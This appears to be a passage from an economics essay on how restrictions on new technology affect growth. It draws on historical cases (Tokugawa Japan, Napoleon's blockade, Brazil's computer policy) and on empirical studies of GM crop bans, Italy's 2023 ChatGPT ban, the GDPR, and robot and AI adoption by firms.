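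Britain industrialised while Japan was closed. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese income per person was about 53% of the British level in 1600 and 23% in 1870. His early figures are rough, but no plausible correction would remove the fall. Japan grew slightly richer over those years, so it became poorer only relative to Britain.

Japan's closure to foreign goods explains little of the gap between Japanese and British incomes. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown compared Japan's prices before and after it opened to trade in 1859, and concluded in 2005 that the gains from trade had been worth at most about 9% of national income. On Maddison's figures for 1870, that is less than 3% of the gap. But their method assumes that production techniques stayed the same, so it leaves out everything Japan might have learned from foreigners.

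Japan could have lost far more from that missed learning, but it might not have industrialised even if it had been open. China and India had much more contact with European traders, and Maddison estimates that both had lower GDP per person than Japan in 1870. Britain ruled India by then and China had been through wars and rebellions, so neither case shows how an open, independent Japan would have fared. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat the whole gap as income Japan lost by closing itself off.

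After the Tokugawa government fell in 1868, the new government hired thousands of foreign experts and sent students abroad. The first railway opened in 1872. A spinning mill with about 10,500 spindles opened in Osaka in 1883, using machines from Lancashire, and by 1897 Japan was exporting more cotton yarn than it imported. Treaties with Western powers had limited most Japanese import tariffs to about 5%, so the spinners caught up with little protection from foreign yarn.

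The Japanese firms' success is hard to reconcile with the trade model in which Home's inexperienced bookkeepers could never catch up. These firms could buy machines that already contained a century of British improvements, and their workers earned much less than Lancashire's. Tokugawa Japan had also already developed large cities, busy internal markets and a large reading public, and from 1720 the shoguns let in more Western books, which scholars studied in Dutch.

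Japan caught up quickly in spinning, but its living standards took much longer. Income per person was still about 28% of the British level in 1913 and reached 95% in 1973, more than a century after the restrictions ended, with a devastating war in between. As in Comin and Mestieri's diffusion data, getting the machines did not by itself close the income gap.

### The French spinners behind Napoleon's blockade

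In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, and Britain had about 18,000. The French government had tried to close this gap by sending out industrial spies, paying the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders and subsidising French firms that bought their machines. But Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and French spinners lacked experience. At the start of the Napoleonic blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn cost in London.

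Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods in 1806 to weaken Britain, not to help French spinners. He disliked cotton because France had to import it, and would have preferred his subjects to wear wool, linen and silk. British merchants still smuggled goods through whichever ports they could reach, mostly in southern Europe, so British yarn became much harder to get in northern France than in the south.

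Juhász (2015) uses this accident as a natural experiment in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*. She reconstructed trade routes from a shipping newspaper and measured each French district's distance from London before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land because ships were cheaper. The average distance rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres by land to 1,055. She then compared the growth of mechanised spinning between districts with larger and smaller increases in distance.

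The number of spindles in the French Empire almost quadrupled between 1803 and 1812, from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Most of the growth was in the north, while spinning firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Districts with a fairly large rise in distance are predicted to have gained more spinning capacity than districts with a fairly small rise, by an amount about equal to the average district's total in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition and had no new machines to adopt, show no such effect. This makes it less likely that the north was doing better at everything.

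The effect outlasted the wars. Each extra spindle that a district had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, but by 1828 cotton made up 7.5% of its exports, so French spinners could sell in markets where no tariff protected them. The wider regional economy benefited for less time. In the published version of the study, Juhász (2018) finds that the protected districts had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

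Comparing districts cannot show whether France as a whole gained. In one northern district, yarn cost two to three times the pre-blockade London price, partly because raw cotton had become more expensive, and weavers and their customers had to pay the higher price. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the wars, which may have helped the industry survive at home. The export figures are the best answer to that objection, but they don't measure what the protection cost.

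In France, at least in the first years of the wars, most of the new spinning capacity came from new firms. They had to compete with one another, which worked against the complacency that protection often causes. They still took a long time to become good at mechanised spinning. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, find that French mills learned to organise it by trial and error. A ban on the machines would also have postponed that learning.

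### Keeping out goods and keeping out techniques

The blockade kept British yarn out of France and gave French firms a stronger reason to use British methods. The ribbon-loom bans, by contrast, stopped a town's weavers from using the better method even when rivals were using it. Both are forms of protection, and people who defend one often cite examples of the other.

| | Foreign goods could enter fairly freely | Foreign goods largely kept out |
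|---|---|---|
| **Firms could use the new technique** | Japan after 1868 | Northern France during the blockade |
| **Firms could not use it, or had little access to it** | Ottoman printing, if there was a ban | Tokugawa Japan |

*Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* (Leber, 2025) describes a 1588 decree in which Sultan Murad III allowed two Italian merchants to import printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. If a ban on local printing existed, it kept Ottoman Muslims from learning the trade while letting foreign printers supply Ottoman readers.

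A government would be following the French example if it kept out foreign AI accounting software but let its accountants use a domestic product. A domestic software industry might grow behind the barrier. Meanwhile, the accountants would work with worse or more expensive tools, as French weavers worked with expensive yarn, and could lose foreign clients as a result. Banning AI from accounting altogether would do the same harm without giving anyone practice with the technology. The French case therefore does not support restricting adoption, although it undermines the idea that any barrier to foreign technology must leave a country behind.

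Juhász is cautious about applying her result even to trade policy. She told the American Economic Association that this kind of protection makes sense only for countries behind the technological frontier (Smith 2018, *Testing the infant-industry argument*). She also pointed out that multinational firms now move know-how and people across borders far more easily than anyone could in 1806. If foreign companies will set up locally and train staff, a country may not need to shut out their products to learn from them.

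### Why the memorable cases mislead

Historians can follow a single case closely enough to see a mechanism at work. They know when the Tilbury boycott happened, what the union demanded and which shipping line went elsewhere, and an average across 23 countries can't provide evidence that direct. But people remember these cases because something dramatic happened. If 200 towns banned a loom and 20 later lost their cloth trade, while 20 of 200 similar towns that allowed it also lost theirs, the bans would have made no difference. A writer could still cite the 20 towns that banned the loom and lost their trade as cautionary tales.

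Retelling has also embellished these stories, and in two of them the most quotable detail has the weakest evidence. In a popular version of the ribbon loom's history, the city council of Danzig had the inventor secretly drowned or strangled to protect the weavers. That story comes from an Italian book of 1636, which repeats what a traveller said he had seen about 50 years earlier. The claim that the Ottomans made printing punishable by death likewise rests on the account of a Frenchman writing a century after the event.

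Restrictions that worked rarely appear in collections like this one. In 1960 an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. West Germany and Britain had already adopted it, and thousands of children whose mothers had taken the drug were born with severe defects. The United States avoided most of that harm because it delayed approval. To find out how often delay hurts a country, researchers would need to choose which restrictions to study before knowing how they turned out, and include obscure ones.

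## Measured effects of bans and restrictions

Economists have estimated the losses from some restrictions by comparing the people or firms subject to them with similar ones elsewhere. They have done this for bans on growing genetically modified (GM) crops, Brazil's exclusion of foreign computer makers, Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT and the EU's data-protection law. Such comparisons can quantify the forgone gain, which case histories rarely do.

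### Genetically modified crops

Since 1996, farmers in some countries have planted genetically modified cotton, maize, soybeans and rapeseed. One type of added gene lets a crop survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and another makes it produce a toxin that kills certain insect larvae. Neither raises yields in a field free of weeds and pests. Only 29 countries allow farmers to grow these crops commercially, and another 42 allow them to be imported but not grown.

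Opposition to GM crops in Europe came mainly from campaigners and a public that had just lived through the mad cow disease scandal. Incumbents had little to do with most of these bans. According to Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, European farmers and biotech companies were as eager for the new seeds as American ones. The bans are easier to study because countries didn't impose them in response to poor farm performance. Before 1996, the countries that later banned GM crops and those that later approved them had similar incomes, growing conditions and farm productivity.

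Countries sometimes banned GM crops to protect their exports. Mexico's legislators permitted GM soybeans in 2012, then immediately withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing their exports to the EU. Many African governments also ban GM crops with European customers in mind. In Desmet and Parente's theory, larger markets weaken resistance to new techniques, but in these cases foreign buyers strengthened it. Accountants would have the same reason to avoid AI if their clients refused AI-prepared books.

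#### Comparing crops, countries and years

Hansen and Wingender use data on 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. Suppose that in the ten years after a country approves GM cotton, its cotton yields rise by 60% and its wheat yields by 20%. No GM wheat was on the market, so wheat shows how farming in that country was changing anyway. Cotton gained 40 points more than wheat. But cotton growing may have improved everywhere, so the researchers make the same comparison in countries with a ban. If cotton gained only five points more than wheat there, they attribute the remaining 35 points to approval. (These numbers are invented.)

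The method would give wrong results if governments that approved GM cotton also began helping cotton farmers in other ways, such as by paying for irrigation. Hansen and Wingender can't rule this out completely, but they find that in the ten years before approval, yields of the affected crops relative to other crops followed the same trend in countries that later approved GM crops as elsewhere.

Ten years after approval, farmers used GM seed for about 80% of the affected crops, and Hansen and Wingender estimate that yields were about 40% higher on average. The gains were largest for cotton, which pests damage most, and in warm, poor countries where farmers have fewer other ways to fight pests. They calculate that GM maize could raise yields by 64% in a country like India, but that only cotton yields rise in a country like the United States. American farmers still grow the other GM crops because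 these crops make weeds and pests cheaper to control.

Based on these effects and each country's production, GM crops raised the value of world farm output by about $39 billion in 2019. Output would have been another $69 billion higher if every government had lifted its ban ten years earlier, so the world achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

| Crop | World output in 2019 if nobody had grown GM crops | World output in 2019 if nobody had banned them |
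|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% lower | 13% higher |
| Maize | 7% lower | 28% higher |
| Rapeseed | 2% lower | 26% higher |
| Soybeans | 5% lower | 4% higher |

Cotton came closest to its potential because it is neither food nor animal feed, so growers can export it without special permission. Sub-Saharan Africa lost most from the bans because it is warm and poor, grows a lot of cotton and maize, and depends on farming for much of its income. If crops make up a fifth of a country's income and a ban keeps crop output 10% lower than it could be, the country forgoes about 2% of its income, while the same shortfall would have little effect on Germany's income.

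The $69 billion is a rough figure for what people lost. Hansen and Wingender value the extra crops at existing prices, but 28% more maize would push the price of maize down. They don't subtract the higher price of GM seed or add what farmers would save on weeding and pesticides. The estimates for countries with bans are also extrapolated from the few countries that allow GM crops, since only 2% of the country-crop pairs in the data ever received approval.

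#### Who gets the benefit after prices adjust

A country that bans growing genetically modified (GM) crops can still benefit by importing them. China banned GM soybean cultivation but allowed imports, and went from importing no soybeans in 1995 to buying about a third of world production. Chinese buyers got cheaper soybeans, but China's own output stagnated and the sales went to farmers in the Americas. The ban explains only part of this shift. China also taxed soybean imports at 3%, compared with 65% for cereals, and soybean growing in the Americas was already expanding before GM varieties arrived.

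Estimating such effects properly requires a model in which prices and trade can change. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one that also accounts for consumers who prefer non-GM food. In its preliminary results, moving from a world without GM crops to one in which every country may grow and trade them raises potential yields by 39% to 46% for maize and by more for soybeans and cotton. Crop prices fall by only 1.3% on average, and farmers' wages rise by 0.9%.

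In Barbosa and colleagues' model, Brazilian farmers' wages fall by 2.6%, even though Brazil already has more than a quarter of the world's GM cropland. A plausible reason is that Brazil exports these crops, and their prices fall when everyone can grow more of them. Other countries' bans may therefore have helped Brazilian farmers. Barbosa and colleagues have not yet modeled actual cultivation and import bans, so their figures don't measure what those bans cost.

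Devadoss and Luckstead (2025) modelled Mexico's proposed ban on GM maize imports in *Impacts of Mexico's Proposed Ban of Genetically Modified Corn Imports*. They found that Mexico would have had to replace American maize with more expensive supplies from France, Colombia and Indonesia. American exporters would have had to ship to more distant customers, and welfare would have fallen in many countries. An import ban also stops a country from buying what others grow more cheaply, which it could still do under a cultivation ban alone.

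Qin and Merel (2026) describe China's move from cautious pilot projects to nationwide planting of GM maize and soybeans as part of a food security strategy. The government evidently considers it risky to depend on imports, even though imports had offset much of the cost of its ban.

### Brazil's reserved computer market

In 1977 Brazil's military government began reserving the small-computer market for Brazilian companies so that the country would develop its own technology. It excluded foreign makers of microcomputers almost completely. Brazilian firms made copies of IBM and Apple machines, and business customers had to buy those or go without. The policy lasted until Fernando Collor became president in 1990 and began dismantling it.

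Critics said that the computers were expensive and out of date, but they couldn't prove it from prices alone, because a machine sold in 1990 could do far more than one sold in 1984. Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, therefore estimated what buyers paid for each feature. They collected 2,461 prices for 513 models from a São Paulo newspaper, covering 1984 to 1992. A 16-bit processor, for example, added about 28% to the price of an otherwise identical 8-bit machine. Luzio and Greenstein used these estimates to calculate what a computer with fixed features would have cost in each quarter, then compared the results with similar estimates for the United States.

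Luzio and Greenstein reported in a 1993 working paper that a machine with the features of an average Brazilian computer cost about half as much in the United States in 1984. Brazilians in 1985 were getting the value for money that Americans had got in mid-1981, and by 1990 Brazil was more than five years behind. Brazilian prices, adjusted for quality, still fell by 4.6% a quarter in dollars up to 1990, or about 17% a year, and by 15% a quarter after Collor's election. Brazil's official exchange rate distorts some of the quarterly figures, but not enough to explain a lag of three to five years.

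#### What buyers lost

Luzio and Greenstein estimate that Brazilian buyers lost almost $80 million in 1984 because microcomputers cost more than in the United States. Brazilians spent $126.5 million on legally sold microcomputers that year. At American prices, the same machines would have cost 46.6% less, saving buyers $59 million. Lower prices would also have led people to buy more computers, and each extra machine would have been worth more to its buyer than it cost. Luzio and Greenstein put that additional benefit at about $20 million, using an American estimate of how strongly demand responds to price.

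In the working paper, computer buyers' losses from 1984 to 1988 total $716 million, or 33% of spending. The estimate in the published article is nearly 20%, so the result depends a good deal on the details of the method. In either version, Brazil as a whole lost less than its computer buyers, because some of the extra money they paid went to Brazilian manufacturers as profit. Even by the higher estimate, the buyers' loss did not exceed 0.1% of national income in any year.

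However, this estimate leaves out much of the policy's effect on businesses that used computers. Suppose a computer costs $2,000 abroad and $4,000 in Brazil, and would save a parts supplier $3,000. At the Brazilian price the supplier doesn't buy it, and loses the $1,000 it would have gained at the foreign price. The estimate roughly accounts for such losses, but not for their further effects. The supplier's prices stay higher, which raises costs for a car maker that buys its parts. The supplier's staff also don't learn to use computers, so the next computer would be less useful to them. By the late 1980s, many people in Brazil thought the policy was holding back export industries such as car making, which needed computer-controlled machine tools.

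Protecting one producer can slow adoption across the economy in this way, even where using the technology is legal. The computer makers had the same problem, because the rules made them buy Brazilian components at two to five times the international price.

Smuggling reduced the damage. By some estimates, illegal imports made up 65% of the personal computer market by 1991. Individuals and small firms could buy a smuggled machine and risk a breakdown, but large companies and public bodies could not rely on smuggling because they were too easy to raid. Most of the policy's harm therefore fell on the organisations that could have used the most computers.

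#### What protection left behind

The French cotton spinners became competitive under protection, but Brazil's manufacturers did not. The rules limited competition and new entry, and the technology the firms were trying to match improved every year. Most firms closed, sold out to foreign companies or moved into services soon after the market opened.

But protection also brought Brazil some benefits. *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge* (Tigre and Botelho, 1999) points out that Brazilian banks automated very early, partly because high inflation made fast processing valuable, and that local suppliers helped them do it. Three of those suppliers survived foreign competition. The country's skilled workers and existing factories also helped attract foreign manufacturers in the 1990s.

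Personal computer prices in Brazil fell by half between 1992 and 1996. Brazilians bought more than 1.2 million machines in 1997, including smuggled ones, whereas legal producers had made about 99,000 in 1990. Demand was growing fast everywhere, so opening the market accounts for only part of the increase. Brazil also lost jobs in engineering and component making, which Tigre and Botelho count as a real drawback of opening the market.

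### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and giving users more control over their data. Because the ban came without warning and had nothing to do with the state of the Italian economy, it was a good, though very short, natural experiment.

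#### Three studies of programmers

Researchers looked first at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records what each user does and when. Within three weeks of Italy's ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

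That figure covers only releases, the finished versions of a program that a developer posts for others to download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day was normally about 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. Total activity on the site didn't change significantly. Some developers may have published a few days later than planned.

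Their larger revision, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the draft and reached a different conclusion. Italian users as a whole produced about as much as before. Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about two percentage points more likely to do some productive work on a given day, from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of these users' suggested changes. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems, a fairly routine task, but the evidence is weak.

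Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the early 2023 version of ChatGPT may have held beginners back. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Experienced programmers are more likely to spot a bad answer. ChatGPT may also have just been a distraction.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for beginners. It estimates that the ban reduced output by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, with no significant effect on the rest.

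| Study | Users, including comparison countries | Compared with | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first draft | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Chance of publishing a release halved, total activity unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | Less experienced users did more, experienced ones resolved fewer problems |
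| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output fell 6.4%, and 15.2% among the newest users |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the longer period they studied, since software takes weeks to write and test. That can't be the whole explanation, because their results show output about 8% lower in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The difference in how the teams measured output probably matters more. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did. A beginner who made one small change every day instead of ten changes every other day would look more productive by the first measure and less productive by the second. The two teams also used different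 cutoffs to separate beginners from experienced users.

All these studies probably understate the effect of losing AI altogether. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, remained available throughout the ban. Italians also searched much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which got around the ban by hiding a user's location.

#### The share prices of exposed firms

Investors had to judge how the ban would affect companies' future profits, so share prices might reflect effects that don't show up in a month of coding data. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian firms with firms elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industries. They classed information and professional services as highly exposed to ChatGPT. Relative to their European counterparts, the exposed Italian firms' shares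 did about 9% worse than those of other Italian firms over the four weeks. Small and young firms also did worse than large and old ones.

Losing ChatGPT for a month can't reduce a company's value by 9%. If a firm's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, losing all its profit for a month should reduce its value by about 0.6%. Investors must have expected stricter rules to follow, or something unrelated to the ban was lowering these firms' share prices. The shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation.

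Bertomeu and colleagues found that the ban had no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. They suggest that large companies may have gained from it because it hindered their smaller rivals. If so, much of the 9% gap was value shifting between Italian firms rather than a loss to Italy. The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), no longer mentions the share-price gap. It reports that financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and that forecasts became less accurate.

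#### What a lasting ban would change

When Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT began, the tool was four months old and few firms had reorganised their work around it. Programmers who lost it could go back to the methods they had used the previous autumn. Four weeks was also too short for Italian firms' foreign competitors to train their staff and redesign their services around much more capable systems, as they would during a ban lasting several years.

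Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the estimate is imprecise. If people learn more slowly without the tool, the loss of output could keep growing. But a lasting ban on one product would also give firms time to find or build alternatives. The Italian data don't show which effect would be larger.

### What data protection cost European firms

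The Italian authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. The GDPR lets firms use personal data but requires them to keep it secure, record what they do with it, report breaches and delete it when people ask. These duties raise the cost of holding data, much as a tax would.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, 2024) measured the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. They compared firms operating only within the EU with similar US firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than the American firms.

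These figures don't mean that European firms produced 26% or 15% less. The law was partly meant to make firms hold less personal data, and some of what they deleted may have been of little use to them. To find the economic cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data and computing, then calculated that a 22% rise in the price of data would have made them cut back this much. The equivalent rise was 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers, and it was larger for smaller firms.

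The 22% rise in the cost of data had a small effect on firms' total costs. Data accounts for less than a quarter of firms' combined spending on data and computing, so the cost of the two together rose by about 4%. Both are a small part of total costs, which also include wages, buildings and materials, so total production costs rose by 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Across the industries studied, that comes to €18.1 billion a year.

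The study leaves out multinational companies and any effect on innovation. Innovation may be the more serious omission, because other research that Demirer and colleagues review found that after the GDPR, investment in new technology ventures fell and developers withdrew apps. One of the four authors works for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and has to comply with the law, but the small cost they found gives opponents of the GDPR little support.

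Other estimates vary with what researchers measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits, much less than the 12% that Draghi quoted for small ones. According to the survey, the uneven burden on small firms is a more reliable finding than the size of the average cost. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports a 12% fall in page views and online sales in data from the software company Adobe. Some of the missing visits and sales may still have taken place, but websites could no longer record them without the user's consent.

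None of these figures includes what people gained in privacy. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such benefits are hard to quantify. Their €18.1 billion is about €40 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The law is worth its measured cost if the average resident would pay more than that to have companies handle personal data more carefully. People may well value this protection at more than €40, or at much less. National income doesn't count it because nobody buys or sells it, so a law can make a country slightly poorer on paper while leaving its people better off.

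The GDPR is also a poor guide to how much European rules slow the use of AI, because it raised the price of one input, data, and firms could go on using all their software. The International Monetary Fund has had to assume in its simulations how much the rules slow AI use.

### How large the losses were

For three of the restrictions, it is possible to compare the estimated loss with total income.

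| Restriction | Estimated loss in a year | Share of total income |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on GM crops | $69 billion of output (2019) | About 0.1% of world income |
| Brazil's computer policy | $277 million for buyers (1986, the highest year) | 0.1% of Brazil's income |
| GDPR | €18.1 billion in higher production costs | About 0.1% of EU income |

All three figures come to about 0.1%, which is partly a coincidence because they measure different things. But they are all small because each restriction affected only a small part of the economy. The loss is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the percentage saving that the restriction prevents. In the bookkeeping example, AI cut costs by a quarter. If bookkeeping accounts for 1% of an economy's costs, a ban on using AI for it forgoes a saving of about 0.25%. If AI could save a quarter of costs in a fifth of the economy, a general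 ban would forgo about 5%. These past restrictions therefore provide little evidence about the cost of a broad restriction on AI, but they suggest that a narrow one could cost little.

All three figures measure forgone gains, and none shows that a country became poorer than before. Brazilian computers got better and cheaper every year under protection, but more slowly than they could have. Cotton comes closest to an absolute loss. In Barbosa and colleagues' preliminary results, the world price of cotton is 3.5% lower when every country can grow GM varieties. If one cotton exporter kept its ban in that world, it would earn about 3.5% less for each bale without a larger harvest to make up for it, as happened to Home when Foreign learned to produce bookkeeping more cheaply.

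## Studies of firms: who gains and loses when some automate

Some firms automate while others in the same industry don't, so economists can compare firms that operate under the same laws and sell to the same customers. Their studies of industrial robots find that firms that automate grow and hire while their competitors shrink. Part of that growth is business taken from other firms in the same country, which doesn't make the country richer. The studies therefore give weaker support than they seem to for the warning that countries slow to automate can end up poorer.

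### Robots in Spanish and French factories

In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used a survey from 1990 to 2016 in which Spanish manufacturers reported every four years whether they used robots. They followed 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined the survey. Of these, 644 later adopted robots, and 177 of the adopters then permanently stopped using them.

A simple comparison of firms with and without robots would exaggerate the robots' effect, because firms that buy robots are already larger, more productive and more likely to export. Among almost 100 firms that stayed in the survey throughout, those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while those that never adopted robots cut theirs by more than 20%.

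Koch and colleagues compared each firm before and after it adopted robots, and gave extra weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters beforehand. They estimate that robots raised a firm's output by almost 25% within four years and its employment by about 10%, including jobs for low-skilled workers. Average pay didn't change significantly.

This design supports a cautious causal reading. A firm that has just won a large order may buy robots and hire people at the same time, but it would have grown even without the robots. To check for this, Koch and colleagues tested whether firms that would have robots four years later were already producing more than expected. They estimated that these firms were producing 5% to 7% more. The estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are too imprecise to rule out a real head start.

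Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. They identified 598 that bought robots, using customs records, tax files and suppliers' client lists. These firms were 1% of the total but employed 20% of the workers. The researchers compared the growth of these firms with that of others in the same industry and area, allowing for differences in initial size and productivity. The comparison shows only an association, because it cannot account for why a firm bought robots when it did.

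| | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted robots | 644 of 4,446 | 598 of 55,390 |
| Adopters' output | Up almost 25% in four years | Value added up about 20% in five years |
| Adopters' employment | About 10% more workers | About 11% more hours |
| Labour's share at adopters | Down 5 to 7 percentage points, as a share of production value | Down 4.3 percentage points, as a share of value added |

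At the French firms that automated, workers' total pay rose by about 12%, because they worked more hours at slightly higher wages. The owners' income rose faster, so workers received a smaller share of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and other inputs it buys from outside.

These firms' productivity improved much less than their output. In Spain, total factor productivity rose only in firms that exported, by about 1.3% in the first year after adoption. Koch and colleagues' equation implies a gain of roughly 5% after four years. In France, productivity rose by 2.4% over the five years at the average adopter, and not at all when Acemoglu and colleagues gave large firms more weight. The French figures may understate the improvement because they rely on sales revenue, and adopters seem to have cut their export prices. Even so, most of the growth in output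 probably came from using more workers, equipment and materials, some of which would otherwise have gone to other firms.

### How adopters can hire while their industry loses jobs

Suppose two bookkeeping firms have 100 clients and 100 employees each. The first firm automates, so it needs only 80 employees per 100 clients, and cuts its prices. It soon has 140 clients and 112 employees. Ten of its 40 new clients used to do their own books, but the other 30 came from the second firm, which now has 70 clients and 70 employees. Together, the two firms now serve 10 more clients than before with 18 fewer employees.

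To find automation's effect on jobs across the industry, a researcher must count the 30 jobs that disappeared at the competitor as well as the jobs added at the first firm. A researcher who looked only at the first firm would conclude that automation creates jobs.

Both robot studies tested for such losses. Koch and colleagues estimate that Spanish firms without robots lose about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to a half, or about 2% for every ten percentage points. But when they measured adoption by the number of robots installed in each industry, the estimated job losses were no longer statistically significant. In France, a firm's hours worked fell by about 1% on average when adoption among its competitors was ten percentage points higher, or by 2.5% when larger firms were given more weight.

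Acemoglu and colleagues then estimated the combined effect on manufacturing jobs. Adopters' hiring raised employment by 0.7%, but their competitors' losses lowered it by 3.9%, for a net loss of about 3.2%. The size of this loss is uncertain. It falls to about 1.2% when they compare firms within broader industries. Comparing whole industries gives losses of between 1.4% and 2.9%, none of them statistically significant at the 5% level. These calculations also leave out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods create elsewhere in the economy.

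The two bookkeeping firms together produced 5% more with 9% fewer people, so their country could become richer if the 18 surplus workers found other jobs. We can't tell from the French data whether the same happened in France, because the estimate of competitors' lost value added is too imprecise to show whether total output in the affected industries rose or fell.

### American robots and Mexican jobs

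If the second bookkeeping firm is in another country, the first firm's work for the 30 clients it takes from the second becomes new exports for its country. Mexico was exposed to this kind of loss because many of its factories assembled goods for the United States, often from American parts, and robots in the United States could do some of that assembly more cheaply.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. He counted a place as exposed to American robots if its export factories in 1990 belonged to industries in which American firms had relied heavily on Mexican imports and later installed many robots. Because American firms might have bought robots in response to changes in Mexico, such as rising wages, he predicted American adoption from robot purchases in nine European countries, which bought little from Mexico. He found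 that employment in the exposed places had not followed a different path from employment elsewhere between 1970 and 1990, before robots mattered. This design supports a causal reading better than the French comparison does.

In an area with average exposure to American robots, the share of working-age people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the 25 years than it would have without them. Across Mexico, that amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs, mostly for machine operators with little schooling. Exports per worker rose by about $8,200 on average between 2004 and 2014, but in an area with average exposure they would have risen by about $1,600 more without the robots. Exposed areas also had fewer exporting plants. Some American companies may have moved work home, while others may never have sent it to Mexico.

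The estimated effect on exports disappears when small areas count as much as large ones, so it depends on what happened in the bigger labour markets. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, also found that American robots slowed Mexico's export growth, but found no effect on overall wage employment. The loss of exports is therefore better established than the loss of jobs, though it may be unusual. Faber cites a study of many countries in which robots increased rich countries' imports from developing countries on average, although not in the United States.

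Mexico's experience resembles case B, in which Foreign gets better at making what Home exports. But Mexico had not banned robots, and Faber found no reliable effect of Mexico's own robots on employment. His study therefore shows that a rival's adoption can reduce a country's exports, but not that the country could have prevented the loss by adopting sooner.

A country can win production back from abroad and still have fewer factory jobs. Faber cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that each robot reduced employment in the surrounding American area by about six workers, compared with his own figure of slightly more than one in Mexico.

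### AI in European firms

Evidence on AI is newer and covers a shorter period. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, estimate that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run. They used a survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. Workers at adopting firms also earn more. The gains are concentrated in medium-sized and large firms.

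Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would have the same problem as with robots, since successful firms are more likely to buy new technology. Aldasoro and colleagues instead matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, innovation, finance and management. Suppose 60% of the American firms that resemble one German machine maker use AI, but only 30% of those that resemble another. The researchers treat the first German firm as more exposed to AI, whether or not it uses AI itself, and test whether more exposed firms are more productive. Conditions in Germany can't have caused the difference in adoption between the two groups of American firms.

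However, the two German firms also differ in the traits used to match them. A well-managed firm that innovates a lot is probably more productive with or without AI. The 4% is a causal effect only if the study's other controls fully account for such advantages. Otherwise, it is probably too high. The design is still more informative than a simple correlation.

The study attributes the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software. Firms have to pay for that capital, so total factor productivity may have risen by less than 4%. The survey also counts big data analytics as AI, and a paper published in January 2026 can't measure the much more capable systems released since then. Its estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a restriction would cost today.

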